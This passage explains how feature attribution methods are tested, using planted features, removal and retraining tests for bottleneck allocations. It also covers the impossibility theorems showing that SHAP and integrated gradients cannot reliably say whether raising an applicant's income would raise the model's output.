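A researcher can test attributions with much less guesswork by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. For example, they can train a network on animal photographs in which every picture of a cat, and no other picture, has a small mark in the corner. A faithful attribution for "cat" should highlight the mark.

The researcher has to confirm that the network uses the mark, because it might still recognise cats by their ears. One way is to add the mark to photographs of dogs and check that the prediction changes to "cat". Even then, the attribution test covers only an artificial shortcut, and a method that finds a bright mark in a fixed place may do worse when the evidence is spread over a whole animal.

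Planted features would be a good test of noise masks, because they could show whether the bits appear at the planted feature or at neighbouring locations that have absorbed information about it. Such tests of noise masks are hard to find. Running a fitted mask on a synthetic benchmark with controlled images, such as CLEVR-XAI or FunnyBirds, would be a sensible next step.

### Tests for per-variable allocations

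The evidence so far is about noise added to trained networks. It has almost no bearing on allocations from the distributed bottleneck, which come from a different model and are used to answer a different question. It is unclear whether anyone has tested those allocations by removal, retraining or planted features. The nearest equivalents in Murphy and Bassett's work are the logic circuits and two-colour patterns, where they knew which inputs determined the output. Murphy's copying test intervenes directly on a bottlenecked transformer, but not on an allocation among input variables.

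A removal test would be easy to run on a bottlenecked model. The analyst could replace a row's code for one variable with the code from another row, then measure the loss in accuracy. Variables that receive no bits need no test, since the model cannot respond to them. For the other variables, ranking by bits could give a different order than ranking by lost accuracy, because three bits about the hour may matter less for accuracy than one bit about whether it is a working day.

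Training with noise would make this test somewhat fairer, because the decoder learns to handle the noise added at that bottleneck strength. Other interventions can still give it unfamiliar inputs. For example, if an analyst combines one applicant's income code with another's age code, and the two columns are correlated, some of the combinations will not have appeared in training.

A retraining test such as ROAR could reject an allocation that correctly describes the original model. If the table contains two copies of a column, deleting the one with all the bits and retraining would move the bits to the other copy without reducing accuracy, which ROAR would count as a failure of the allocation. The researcher can avoid this by planting a column whose information no other column contains.

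### What the impossibility results rule out

A proof can cover every model in a class, whereas tests only sample a method's behaviour. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a popular family of attributions cannot be used to reliably answer some simple questions, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the model's output. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

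The proof needs two properties of the attribution. Completeness means that the scores for one input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output over a baseline, which may be a single blank input or the training data:

Σ Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity applies to models that add up separate functions of each feature, f(x) = Σ f_j(x_j). It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

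Together the two properties leave no freedom in such a model. Linearity reduces the score of feature j to that of a one-feature model, and completeness then fixes it:

Φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

This score compares the output at the applicant's value with the output at the baseline. It doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the applicant's value. Suppose the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 1 unit. In one model, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising beyond the applicant's income. In another, it rises from 0 to 2 at an income of 0.5, falls back to 1 at the applicant's income and keeps falling. Income scores 1 in both models, but a raise would help the applicant in the first and hurt in the second. In a third model, the output rises from 0 to 1 at an income of 0.5, then falls steadily back to 0 at the applicant's income. Income scores 0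 there, even though the output is falling at a rate of 2 per unit of income.

The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood in question, so that a model can change its behaviour inside the neighbourhood and compensate outside it. The class of models must be rich enough to contain such functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these conditions, no rule that a user applies to the scores can have better worst-case rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers than random guessing.

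This is a worst-case statement, and a particular model may behave much better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets and report that these methods can also fail on average over models. As an example of the practical consequences, they quote a study of clinical trials that mistook Shapley values near zero for proof that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival.

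Noise masks do not satisfy the theorem's premises of completeness and linearity. They are not complete because their scores add up to a number of bits rather than a difference in output, which can be negative even though KL divergences cannot. They are not linear because the search can drop one of two features if the other is enough, even though either would get a high score alone. An allocation fits the theorem even less, since it gives each variable one average for the whole dataset and has no baseline input. The narrowing bottleneck is an exception because it uses the integrated gradients formula, which makes it complete and linear for the features of its hidden layer, so the theorem probably covers questions about those features.

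The theorem does not apply to the other bottleneck methods, but they still cannot answer the applicant's question. A number of bits has no sign, so it cannot show whether a higher income would raise or lower the output.

An allocation of exactly zero bits rules out any dependence of the bottlenecked model's output on that feature, which a zero from SHAP or integrated gradients cannot do, as the third income model shows. A positive allocation is weaker evidence, because the bits may distinguish only incomes that are far apart, in which case a small raise would not change the output.

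Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what question to answer, then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. To learn how a raise would affect an applicant's result, a bank can enter higher incomes and see how its model's output changes. This works on the model the bank already runs and needs no theory of attribution, but the inputs must still describe applicants who could exist.
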